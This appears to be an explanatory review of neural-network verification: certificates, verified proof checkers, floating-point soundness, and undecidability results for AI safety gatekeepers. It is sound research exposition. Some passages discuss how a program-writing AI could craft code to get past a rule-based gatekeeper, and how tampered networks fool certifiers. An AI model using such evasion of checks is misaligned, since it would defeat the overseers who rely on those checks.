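This is true, but it does not prove that y ≥ 0. For y to be −1, the first unit would have to output 0 while the second outputs 1. The first unit outputs 0 only if both inputs are 0, and the second outputs 1 only if x₁ is 1, so y cannot be −1. The ranges do not capture this connection between the units.

Better verifiers keep some of the connection by using straight lines as bounds. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. Putting x₁ − x₂ in place of z gives

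y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0, so y is at least −0.5. This bound is better but still doesn't prove the property.

Splitting the problem into cases solves this. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit outputs x₁ − x₂, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x₁ + x₂. Neither expression can be negative, which proves the property for every input in the square. The first unit needs no split because x₁ + x₂ is never negative.

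Verifiers for larger networks repeat this process many times. They calculate bounds, split on a unit whose sign is still uncertain, calculate tighter bounds in each case, and split again where necessary.

### Why exact verification is hard

In the worst case, a verifier has to split on every uncertain unit. Thirty such units would give 2³⁰ cases, more than a billion. Tighter bounds settle the sign of more units without a split.

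No known method can quickly decide for every network whether a given property holds. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes this problem as NP-complete even in simple cases. Roughly, this means that it is quick to confirm that a particular input violates the property, but a fast way to decide whether any such input exists would also give a fast way to solve thousands of other difficult problems.

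One of those problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a long list of conditions such as "a or not b or c". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems that turns 3-SAT into questions about ReLU networks. The translation can go like this:

1. Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
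2. For the condition "a or not b or c", add the unit ReLU(b − a − c). It outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds.
3. To rule out values such as 0.5, add the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x. It is 0 when x is 0 or 1, and positive in between.
4. Ask the verifier whether any input makes all of these quantities 0.

Such an input exists exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies the whole list. A verifier that always answered quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

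NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. A well-known set of tests uses 45 small networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. The original verification runs took from seconds to days per property, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case.

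### Multipliers that anyone can check

Suppose someone claims that y ≥ 0.1 in the two-unit network. The single input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 refutes this, because it gives y = 1 − 1 = 0. Anyone can check the counterexample by running it through the network, however complicated the program that found it.

A list of examples, however, cannot establish that no input makes y negative. If a verifier only reports that it has checked every input, people have to trust the verifier. It is better if the verifier also produces a *certificate*, data that a simpler program can use to confirm the result.

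Call the outputs of the two units f and g, and suppose some input makes y negative. In each of the two cases, every constraint is linear. The table gives a number to multiply each constraint by.

| Constraint | Multiplier if x₁ ≥ x₂ | Multiplier if x₁ ≤ x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| y − f + g = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| f − x₁ − x₂ = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| g − x₁ + x₂ = 0 | −1 | does not apply |
| g = 0 | does not apply | −1 |
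| x₁ ≥ 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ ≥ 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −y > 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first case, multiplying and adding the left-hand sides gives

(y − f + g) + (f − x₁ − x₂) − (g − x₁ + x₂) + 2x₂ − y = 0

But the same sum has to be greater than 0, because one of its terms is positive and none is negative. The constraints therefore imply 0 > 0, which is impossible, so no input in this case makes y negative. The second column leads to the same contradiction. An equation can be multiplied by any number, but an inequality can be multiplied only by a positive number or zero, because a negative number would reverse it.

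These multipliers are a *Farkas certificate*. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear constraints, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a finite list of linear constraints has no solution. The solver for the linear constraints can produce the multipliers as it works. It may need sophisticated methods to find them, but a checker only has to multiply and add.

A complete certificate for a ReLU network is a *proof tree*. Each branching point records a split, and each endpoint, or leaf, has multipliers that rule out its case. The tree for the two-unit network has one split and two leaves, but the tree for a hard problem can be enormous.

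### A checker with a proof of its own

The verifier Marabou can produce proof trees and has a built-in checker. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the checker is a C++ program that uses the same kind of rounded arithmetic as most verifiers. A rounding error could make a sum that is really zero look negative, so the checker itself also needs to be verified.

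In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) describe a replacement checker they wrote in Imandra. Because Imandra is both a proof assistant and a programming language, they could run the checker and prove it correct in the same language. Imandra calculates with exact numbers of any length, which avoids rounding errors.

In their diagram of what people have to trust, a network and a property go into the verifier, which returns an answer and a certificate. A trusted program then checks the certificate, so nobody has to trust the verifier's search. If the verifier reports an input that violates the property, the program runs that input through the network. If the verifier reports that no such input exists, the Imandra checker goes through the proof tree.

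The checker works down from the top of the tree:

1. At a split on a ReLU unit, it confirms that the unit is one of those in the problem.
2. It works out the new bounds for each of the two cases, and checks both branches.
3. At a leaf, it combines the constraints using the multipliers, and accepts the leaf only if they give a contradiction.

The theorem is that if the checker accepts a tree, the constraints at the top have no solution. The proof relies on two facts. First, a solution to the constraints at a leaf would make every multiplied term zero or positive, so a negative sum shows that the leaf has no solution. Second, each split covers every possibility, so if the constraints at the top had a solution, at least one leaf would have one too.

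Desmartin and colleagues needed only half of Farkas' lemma for this, the half by which a contradiction rules out a solution. The other half guarantees that a certificate exists, which is useful for designing a verifier but irrelevant once you have a certificate. The Imandra proof of the first half is nearly 200 lines long, including supporting lemmas.

The checker was tested on two networks, one with 137 ReLU units that predicts collisions between vehicles on curved paths, and one with 32 ReLU units that steers a robot.

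| Average time per problem | Collision network | Robot network |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou finds the proof | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Marabou's own checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Desmartin and colleagues gave the Imandra checker 456 proofs, and it accepted all of them. They report that it took about 4.6 to 4.8 times as long as Marabou's solving and checking combined, so finding a proof and then checking it in Imandra takes between five and six times as long as using Marabou alone. They attribute the slowness mainly to exact arithmetic and to data structures that they chose to make the proof easier. The extra time is reasonable for a safety property that people prove once and rely on for years.

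The tests were easy, however. Desmartin and colleagues left out proofs larger than 5 megabytes and switched off some of Marabou's shortcuts, which infer tighter bounds from the behaviour of ReLU units. Marabou needs these shortcuts for larger problems. The checker has code to handle them, but Desmartin and colleagues have not proved that code correct.

The theorem also starts from a list of equations and bounds, not from the network file or the property as an engineer wrote it. If the program that translates the network leaves out a connection, the checker can correctly certify a result about the wrong network. Desmartin and colleagues hope to extend the proof to cover this translation.

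### Certificates for somewhat larger networks

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that combines Marabou with a solver for logic problems. The verifier writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format, so an existing program, Carcara, can check them. Carcara uses exact arithmetic and is much smaller than the verifier, but nobody has proved it correct.

The tests of PICID used networks with between 64 and 1,024 neurons. More than 99 per cent of the proofs that Carcara finished checking were valid. Most of the failures came from one set of 20 problems about safety certificates for control systems. In its fastest configuration, PICID reported that ten of these problems had no violating input. Carcara accepted six of the ten proofs, rejected two, and reported gaps in the other two.

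PICID deliberately leaves such a gap when a set of multipliers fails an internal test, marking that step as unproved and continuing. In one case PICID wrongly reported that there was no violating input, although Marabou had found one, and the gaps in the proof showed which cases PICID might have got wrong. A verifier without certificates would have given the same wrong answer without warning.

Checking proofs about these networks takes a lot of time and memory. On the ACAS Xu problems, PICID's fastest configuration took about ten minutes on average to show that no violating input existed, and Carcara took about 17 minutes to check a proof. Checking ran out of time or memory on 11 of the 110 proofs. NeuralSAT, a faster verifier, solved all 180 problems in this test, but its own checker confirmed only 58 of its 135 results that no violating input exists. That checker also relies on a solver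 that rounds its arithmetic.

Shorter proofs would help. A verifier adds lemmas about bounds to a proof as it works, and often never uses many of them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents PICID, which removes the unused lemmas by working backwards from the leaves of the proof tree. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, which is still work in progress, proposes proving the property for a smaller, approximate network, and proving separately that anything true of the small network is also true of the original.

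### Proving the certifying program correct

Certificates are unnecessary if there is a proof that the verifying program never gives a wrong answer. Such a proof is close to impossible for a program like Marabou, which is large and changes often. Tobler and colleagues estimate that proving a program correct takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. They therefore chose a much simpler method and proved their program correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

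The method uses a *Lipschitz bound*, a limit on how fast a network's output can change as its input moves. For each pair of classes, the program calculates a number L such that moving the input by a distance ε changes the gap between the two classes' scores by at most εL. If the leading class is ahead of every other class by more than the corresponding εL, no change of size ε can alter the classification.

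The two-unit network can show how this works. Treat f and g as the scores of two classes, so that y is the first class's lead. The first step turns the inputs into x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which multiplies every distance by √2. ReLU never increases a distance. Subtracting one score from the other can multiply it by up to √2 again. Multiplying these factors gives

L = √2 × √2 = 2

If both inputs are 0.5, then y = 1, so the program can certify any ε below 0.5. This is the best possible result, because lowering x₂ by 0.5 makes y equal to 0. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.5, then y = 0.5 and the program can certify only values below 0.25, although the input would have to move by about 0.35 to remove the lead. The method is sound, but it is incomplete because it fails to certify some values of ε that are safe.

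The program is very fast, though, because it calculates the Lipschitz bounds once and then needs only a few subtractions and comparisons for each new input. It can run alongside the network and certify individual outputs as they appear.

Tobler and colleagues took the idea from an earlier certifier, which had no machine-checked proof, and found three flaws in that certifier that an attacker could exploit. They showed the most dramatic one on a network that recognises handwritten digits, by repeatedly halving the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier then calculated Lipschitz bounds that were far too small. It reported that the network was accurate and robust on 98.42 per cent of 10,000 test images, but Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks on 8,682 of the images it had certified.

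A second flaw was that the certifier always accepted an output in which every class had the same score, although the slightest change could then put one class ahead. The third came from rounding. The earlier method for estimating Lipschitz bounds was also unsound in principle, since it could return a bound that was too low. Proving the new program correct ruled out all of these faults, because the proof covers the code as well as the mathematical idea behind it.

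A verifier with certificates can handle many kinds of property, and engineers can improve it without redoing the checker's proof, but every result needs its own check. The Dafny program needs no certificates, but it handles only robustness and sometimes fails to certify a robust output. Isac and colleagues mention an attempt to combine the advantages of both approaches in a more general verifier written and proved correct in Rocq, but so far it can handle networks of only a few neurons.

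### Networks with one-bit neurons

Certified results are easier to get if engineers choose a network that suits the proof, such as a *binarised* network, in which each neuron's output has only two possible values. Verifying such a network is a problem in pure logic, and good proof formats and checkers that have been proved correct already exist for logic solvers.

In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a solver and a checker that handle binarized neurons directly, without first translating them into many simpler logical conditions. They produced fully certified results for 99 per cent of their questions about whether a violating input exists, compared with 62 per cent for the best earlier method.

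They also answered questions about roughly how many inputs violate a property, with certified results for 86 per cent of the questions, up from 4 per cent. A rough count is useful for safety because a network that fails on one input in a billion may be acceptable when one that fails on one in ten is not. Counting is possible because a binarised network with binary inputs has a finite number of possible inputs.

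### What verifiers could do in 2026

The annual competition best shows what verifiers can do without certificates. In July 2026, its organisers ran 13 verifiers on the main track's 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with case splitting on a graphics processor, came first. It settled 94 per cent of the problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding an input that violated it in 1,182.

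The table shows a selection of the problems, with the best results that any verifier achieved unless it says otherwise.

| Network | Size | Problems | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, advice to aircraft | 300 neurons | 186 | 139 proved, 47 disproved |
| Sentence classifiers | 128 hidden neurons | 1,080 | 418 proved, 662 disproved |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million weights | 200 | 139 proved, 39 disproved |
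| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million weights | 18 | 18 proved |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 weights | 200 | 123 proved by the winner, 200 by another verifier |
| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million weights | 45 | none proved, 36 disproved |

The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard its properties are to prove. VGGNet16 has almost 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGGNet16 and fewer than two thirds of the transformers' properties. Some of the VGGNet16 problems allow only one pixel to change, so most of the network's units probably never change sign. *Transformers*, the type of network behind today's language models, multiply together quantities that both depend on the input, and simple case splitting does not make those multiplications linear. The people who set the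 transformer problems had also removed the easy ones.

Nearly all the image problems concern local robustness, and the permitted changes are tiny. One group consists of six image classifiers trained to make robustness easier to prove. Four of them sort small colour photographs into ten classes, and the other two use 200 classes. One ten-class network, trained for changes of up to 2 in each colour value on a scale from 0 to 255, classifies about 84 per cent of test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could also prove robustness to those changes for 66 per cent of all test images. For the version trained for changes of up to 8, the figures are about 57 and 35 per cent. About 5 per cent of the 60,000 proof attempts across the six networks reached the time limit of 1,000 seconds.

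Verifiers can prove more interesting properties of small networks. Two verifiers settled all 80 problems about whether a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor drone stable across a range of conditions, proving the property in 68. A new format for stating properties also lets people compare two networks, or the same network on two inputs. One group of 50 problems used this format to test whether an ACAS Xu network's output always moves in the expected direction as an input changes, and the property was false in all 50.

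None of the competition's problems covered a whole language model. The sentence classifiers come closest, since one of them detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. But a separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that classifies those numbers.

### When no one checks the proof

The competition's organisers have no certificates to check, so they find mistakes by comparing the verifiers' answers. If one verifier reports that a property holds and another reports that it doesn't, the second has to produce an input that violates the property. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing. But a verifier that wrongly reports that a property holds still earns the points if nobody finds a violating input.

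That makes the transformer results hard to interpret. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the overall winner. It may have a better method for transformers, but it also received seven penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples on a set of 72 problems about distorted digits. The people who set the transformer problems had discarded any for which they found a violating input, and they warn that the remaining ones may not expose an unsound verifier. A certificate for each of the 200 results would show whether ACT's proofs are correct.

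Another set of problems contains violating inputs planted where ordinary searches tend to miss them. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty there, and NeuralSAT received eight. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which Anthropic's AI system Claude wrote over two months, received none in the whole main track. That good record cannot prove the program is sound, and few people are likely to read its code closely.

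Ladner and colleagues say that requiring proofs from every verifier is a longer-term goal. For now, people who rely on the VGGNet16 results have to trust the verifiers. Four of them proved at least 15 of the 18 properties, which is some reassurance, but several use similar methods to calculate bounds and could share a mistake.

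## Why can a network with a proved property still misbehave?

A correct proof about a neural network can still mislead the people who rely on it. The computer may run a slightly different function from the one in the proof, or the property may not be the one people wanted. Theorems also show that no method can provide certain guarantees, although they rule out less than people sometimes claim.

### The network in the proof and the network on the machine

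Most verifiers treat a network's weights and outputs as real numbers with unlimited precision. Computers usually store them as *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits. It can store 2²⁴ exactly, because the binary form is a 1 followed by zeros, but 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25 digits, so the computer rounds it back to 2²⁴. Double precision keeps 53 digits and has room for both. Working from left to right,

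2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0 in single precision

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 1 in double precision

The order of the arithmetic also affects the result. If the computer subtracts first, 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 in both formats. A neuron may add up hundreds of products, and the order depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once. When many parts of a processor share the work, the order can change from one run to the next.

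Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, therefore distinguish two kinds of soundness. Suppose the property is that an output is never negative. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its acceptance guarantees that

for every x in R, N(x) ≥ 0

where N is the exact network. It is *practically sound* if its acceptance guarantees that

for every x in R, and every result z that the machine could return for x, z ≥ 0

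A verifier that uses exact arithmetic can still be unsound in practice. The Imandra checker, for example, avoids rounding errors in its own arithmetic, but the proofs it checks are about a network that also computes without rounding.

To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues altered a network that recognises handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on the computer's arithmetic. Some of the altered networks classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly on one computer setup and 0.11 per cent on another. They then ran ten configurations of eight verifiers on 100 test images. A configuration passed if it certified none of the images as robust. All ten passed on the easiest network and four passed on a harder one, but all ten missed the altered behaviour in the remaining two.

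One of those two failures is weaker evidence, because the altered behaviour appeared on none of the eight setups the researchers tried. The other is more worrying, because it needs only a difference in precision. A team could verify such a network in double precision, deploy it in single precision, and get wrong answers almost every time.

### How often rounding matters

The altered networks show what a malicious supplier could do, but not how often rounding makes an ordinary network violate a proved property. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for such violations using the certifier that Tobler and colleagues had proved correct. An input's certificate is a *false certificate* if the running network classifies that input differently from another within the permitted distance ε.

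False certificates were easy to find on three ordinary image networks only when ε was below about two millionths, which is far too small to matter. At the values people normally use, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search found none for any test image.

Murray then changed the digit network's weights so that its rounding errors became about a million times larger. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the search found a nearby image that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the other two networks led to 204 and 370 false certificates. These are minimum counts because the search could have missed some.

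People can probably trust certificates for an ordinary network at the usual distances. But the certifier cannot distinguish an ordinary network from one with amplified rounding errors, which matters to anyone who downloads a network from a stranger.

### What the remedies cost

The original certifier requires the winning class's lead, m, to be greater than Lε, where L limits how fast the lead can change. Murray's version also allows for rounding:

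m − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

E₁ is the most that rounding could have changed the lead at the original input, and E₂ is the most it could change the lead at any input within ε of that one. Increasing L instead would not account for rounding, because rounding can shift an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

For the two-unit network with both inputs at 0.5, L is 2 and the lead is 1, so the original check certifies any ε below 0.5. If rounding could change the lead by up to 0.01 in each run, the new check would require 1 − 2ε − 0.02 > 0, so ε would have to be below 0.49.

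The new check certifies fewer inputs. Murray recovers some of the lost inputs by also running the network in double precision before deployment and measuring how much the single-precision results differ. The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified.

| Task | Exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Pictures of clothing | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
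| Small colour photographs | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| Particle-physics data | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |

The loss on photographs is large because they contain many more numbers, which makes the limit on rounding error large compared with the tiny changes that the certificate has to cover. The size of the network does not explain the loss, since the network for 62 kinds of character has the same architecture and lost little more than one percentage point.

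Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The theory does not cover many of the specialized chips that run networks, or hardware that merges several operations into one. The method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic.

Another remedy is to control how the network runs. If the machine always adds numbers in the same order, a verifier can follow that order and precision and be practically sound, according to Szász and colleagues. *TAO* (2025), which describes a way to check network computations despite rounding, warns that removing the randomness slows the computation and takes engineering effort. The network can also change before it reaches the verifier, because developers usually export it from their training software into an exchange format first. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a system in Lean that uses the same representation to run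 the network and to prove things about it, so no conversion can introduce a difference between the network that runs and the one in the proof.

The most direct remedy is to verify the code that will run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an error this can reveal. Some networks use the function x/(|x| + 1) in place of the S-shaped functions called sigmoids because it takes less computation. In exact arithmetic, it never decreases as x increases. In single precision, though, raising the input from 15 to 15.00000286 lowers the output from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994.

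Manino and colleagues ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of network code, with 15 minutes of processor time for each. On average, the tools answered 11 per cent correctly and 3 per cent incorrectly, and reached no conclusion on the rest. The tool with the most correct answers, 371, also gave 121 wrong ones. The average tool solved 42 per cent of the problems about single layers, but less than 10 per cent of each group of problems about whole networks. The largest of these networks had about 170,000 weights, while specialised verifiers have proved properties of an idealised network with 138 million.

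Progress since then has been uneven. The 2024 version of one tool solved 162 problems without a mistake. The 2025 version solved 231 but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved only 114, again without a mistake. For now, engineers have to choose between a proof about an idealised version of a large network and a proof about the real code of a small one.

### A true theorem about the wrong property

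A proof of local robustness covers only the neighbourhoods of chosen inputs, usually test images. A new photograph will almost certainly lie outside all of them. A fast certifier can check the new photograph, but, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out, a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

In Murray's figures, after allowing for rounding, the certifier certified 76.76 per cent of 500,000 particle-physics measurements, but only 59.13 per cent were both certified and correctly classified. Almost a quarter of the certificates were therefore for wrong answers. Those certificates were still true, because each guaranteed only that small changes to the input would not change the answer.

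A neighbourhood can also contain inputs that ought to get a different answer. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues show a handwritten 0 that the verifier α,β-CROWN altered slightly until the network called it a 6. The altered image looks like a 6. This violates the usual definition of robustness, but most people would say the network was right.

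For one digit network, the verifier reported 695 such counterexamples. Afzal and colleagues checked them by hand and judged the network's new answer reasonable in 79 cases, or about 11 per cent. (They give the rate as 12.86 per cent, which does not match their counts.) To pass the robustness test in those 79 cases, a network would have to keep giving the old answer after the digit had changed.

The neighbourhood also leaves out many changes that should make no difference. Moving a digit two pixels to the left changes many pixels greatly, so the new image is usually far from the old one by this measure. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, gives a more serious example, which it calls "a specification problem before it is a verification problem". People who spread false information crop pictures, rewrite captions and put genuine material in a misleading context, and none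 of these changes is small in the sense that a robustness certificate requires.

Some safety properties of networks have exact formulas, such as a requirement that the pump's controller never request more than 100 millilitres per hour. There is no accepted formula for honesty or harmlessness. To prove that a language model is honest, people would first have to define which of its possible answers are honest. That depends on what the model represents as true, and there is no agreed way to determine this from its weights. Harmlessness depends on what happens after the network produces an answer, since the same sentence about a drug's maximum dose could help a nurse and endanger someone else.

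People could use a substitute for harmlessness, such as "a second network scores every answer as harmless". This is a formula, so a verifier could in principle work on it. But the theorem would be about the second network's scores, so a harmful answer that the second network mistakenly scored as harmless would still satisfy the property.

Defining a safety property and checking whether a network has it are different problems, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) discusses them separately. On checking, it reports Agarwal's result that deciding whether a network has a stated alignment property for every input is NP-hard, even for simple networks that pass information in one direction. For systems that can run any program, no algorithm can decide this in every case.

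| Property | Accepted formula? | Main obstacle to a proof |
|---|---|---|
| A small network never requests a rate above 100 | Yes | Little, if the verifier can handle its size |
| A large image classifier is robust near a given photograph | Yes | The number of cases |
| A program performs no forbidden operation, whatever the program is | Yes | No method works for every program |
| A language model is honest | No | Nobody has stated what to prove |

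Faster computers and better verifiers will help with the image classifier. They will not help with honesty until someone defines it.

### What the finite-rulebook theorem rules out

In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Several recent papers apply this and related theorems to AI safety.

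Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that writes programs, and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each may run. The main theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The assistant can write any program, with no limit on its running time or memory.
- The rules concern only what a program visibly does.
- Every verdict needs finite evidence that a machine can check.

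Suppose the rule is that a program must never perform a certain forbidden operation. Pérez-Acle proves that no rulebook of this kind can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. The argument goes like this:

1. Take any program M. Write a new program that runs M out of sight and performs the forbidden operation if M ever stops.
2. The new program is safe exactly when M runs for ever.
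3. If the rulebook covered every safe program, a search through all possible evidence would eventually confirm that M runs for ever, whenever that is true.
4. Running M would eventually confirm that it stops, whenever that is true.
5. Doing both at once would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

Anyone who runs an unsafe program for long enough will see it break the rule, but no amount of watching can confirm that a program is safe.

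One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that checks whether each even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if one is not. The program is safe exactly when the Goldbach conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November. The program passed tests of up to a million steps, but these do not settle whether it is safe.

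Another example is a program that searches for evidence that would lead a given rulebook to approve it, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. If the rulebook never approves an unsafe program, it can't approve this one, so the search never ends and the program is safe. Anyone who knows that the rulebook is sound can work this out, and a second rulebook that includes this knowledge could approve the program. But the second rulebook could not approve a similar program written about itself.

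With a time limit, the gatekeeper can decide every case by running the program in isolation until time runs out. But no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. A program could run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of the verdict, so any verdict that arrived early enough for the program to act on would be wrong.

These programs are unusual. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. A test of eight steps missed up to 30 per cent of the unsafe programs of a given length, but a test of 128 steps missed none. The theorem therefore matters more when an AI system might be writing programs to get past the gatekeeper than when its mistakes are accidental.

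### An incompleteness theorem and a conclusion that does not follow

Hasan (2026) uses a different method in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a million random digits almost certainly have much higher complexity than a million zeros. Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should follow as one string, and calls the string compliant if the output obeys the policy.

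The theorem assumes a formal theory that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list. For any large enough n, such a theory cannot prove, for any particular string, that it is compliant and has complexity above n. If it could, a short program could search the proofs for the first such statement and print the string it mentions. Suppose n = 20,000 and the search program takes 10,000 bits plus the roughly 15 bits needed to write n. The program is then a description of the string about 10,015 bits long, which contradicts the proved statement that every description of the string is longer than 20,000 bits.

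Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant strings of high complexity does not follow from the theorem. The theorem rules out proving together that a string complies and that it has high complexity, and the difficulty may lie entirely in proving the complexity. For example, half of all binary strings comply with the policy "the first digit is 0", which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant strings are common. A verifier can certify every one of them by reading that digit, however complex the rest of the string is.

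Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof to each output instead of relying on a verifier that covers everything. This may be good engineering, but the theorem does not support it. Hasan's verifier already accepts a separate proof for each string, so if a compliant string had no proof in the theory, the system would have nothing to attach.

### Why particular systems can still have proofs

A property can be proved of one program even if no method can decide it for every program. The halting problem has no general solution, but a program that only prints "hello" clearly stops. Similarly, Rice's theorem did not prevent people from proving seL4 correct, because they needed a proof about only one kernel.

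Many neural networks also fail to meet the theorem's assumptions. An image classifier performs a fixed number of operations and then stops. If its inputs come from a finite set, someone could in principle decide any stated property by trying every input. This is hopeless in practice, since even a small digit image with 784 pixels and 256 shades of grey allows about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possibilities, but the obstacle is the amount of calculation, not undecidability. The theorem is more relevant to an AI agent that writes and runs its own programs.

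In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They propose building models from operations that already have proofs, in an architecture that always stops. Choosing a function to judge whether outputs match human values is a separate problem in their account.

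Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that such a proof covers one fixed system and not whatever it may turn into. The paper proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a safe system will remain safe after modifying itself, and concludes that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can have lasting certificates.

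A changing system can still have a lasting proof. Suppose a system installs a new version of itself only if a checker accepts a proof that the new version is safe and will apply the same rule to its own successors. If the first version is safe and the checker is sound, every later version is safe too. The system will sometimes reject a harmless improvement because it cannot find a proof. Gumbau Mezquita counts methods that require programs to carry proofs as sacrifices for this sort of reason, but a designer may be happy to make the sacrifice.

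Pérez-Acle describes the same compromise for the gatekeeper, which can use any checkable list that includes every program people need to run and no unsafe ones, even if it omits other safe programs. The eBPF verifier in Linux works this way, rejecting any extension that it cannot prove safe. How many safe programs are left out depends on how crude the list is. In an experiment with tiny simulated machines, a rule that banned any machine containing the forbidden operation approved 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five.

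If the pump's designers need only an upper limit, they can avoid analysing the network by passing its output through the cap function, so that the motor receives min(N(x), 100). A one-line proof shows that this is at most 100 for every network N. The designers still have to check the code, because floating-point arithmetic has a special value, "not a number", for results such as 0 ÷ 0, and some ways of programming min would pass it to the motor. The proof also holds when the network outputs 60 millilitres per hour for a patient who needs 5.

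## Can understanding a network produce proofs that people can inspect?

A verifier can prove a property of a network by splitting the problem into thousands of cases, but reading them won't show why the property holds. The one-line proof about min(N(x), 100) is easy to follow, but only because it ignores the network N. Some researchers in *interpretability*, the study of how networks compute their outputs, hope to use what they learn to write shorter proofs that also show why a property holds.

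Running a network on every possible input can prove exactly how it behaves without any understanding of how it works, but this brute-force proof takes the most computation. A proof that uses the network's mechanism can skip most of the inputs, but it has to allow for every way the real network might differ from the simplified description of that mechanism. A larger allowance makes the proven result weaker.

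### Finding the largest of four numbers

The idea of measuring this trade-off comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each network had one layer and about 8,300 weights. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so the researchers could also test them all. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

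A transformer's *attention* determines how much weight each input item gets. In these networks, increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so a 63 gets about 40 times the weight of a 60. The network then copies the most heavily weighted number to its output.

Gross and colleagues used this description to design 102 proof strategies. Each proof starts with a general argument that a certain calculation never overstates a network's accuracy, then records that calculation for one network. Wherever the description leaves something out, the calculation uses the worst case.

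One strategy uses the way attention averages its inputs. It replaces a list such as 3, 17, 50, 9 with simpler lists that keep the largest number and the last one, and fill the other places with copies of a single number from the original, such as 3, 3, 50, 9 and 17, 17, 50, 9. If the calculation shows that the network is right on all the simpler lists, the network must also be right on the original. The table compares this strategy with three others. The accuracy figures are averages over the 151 networks, and the other figures are rounded.

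| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Use only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
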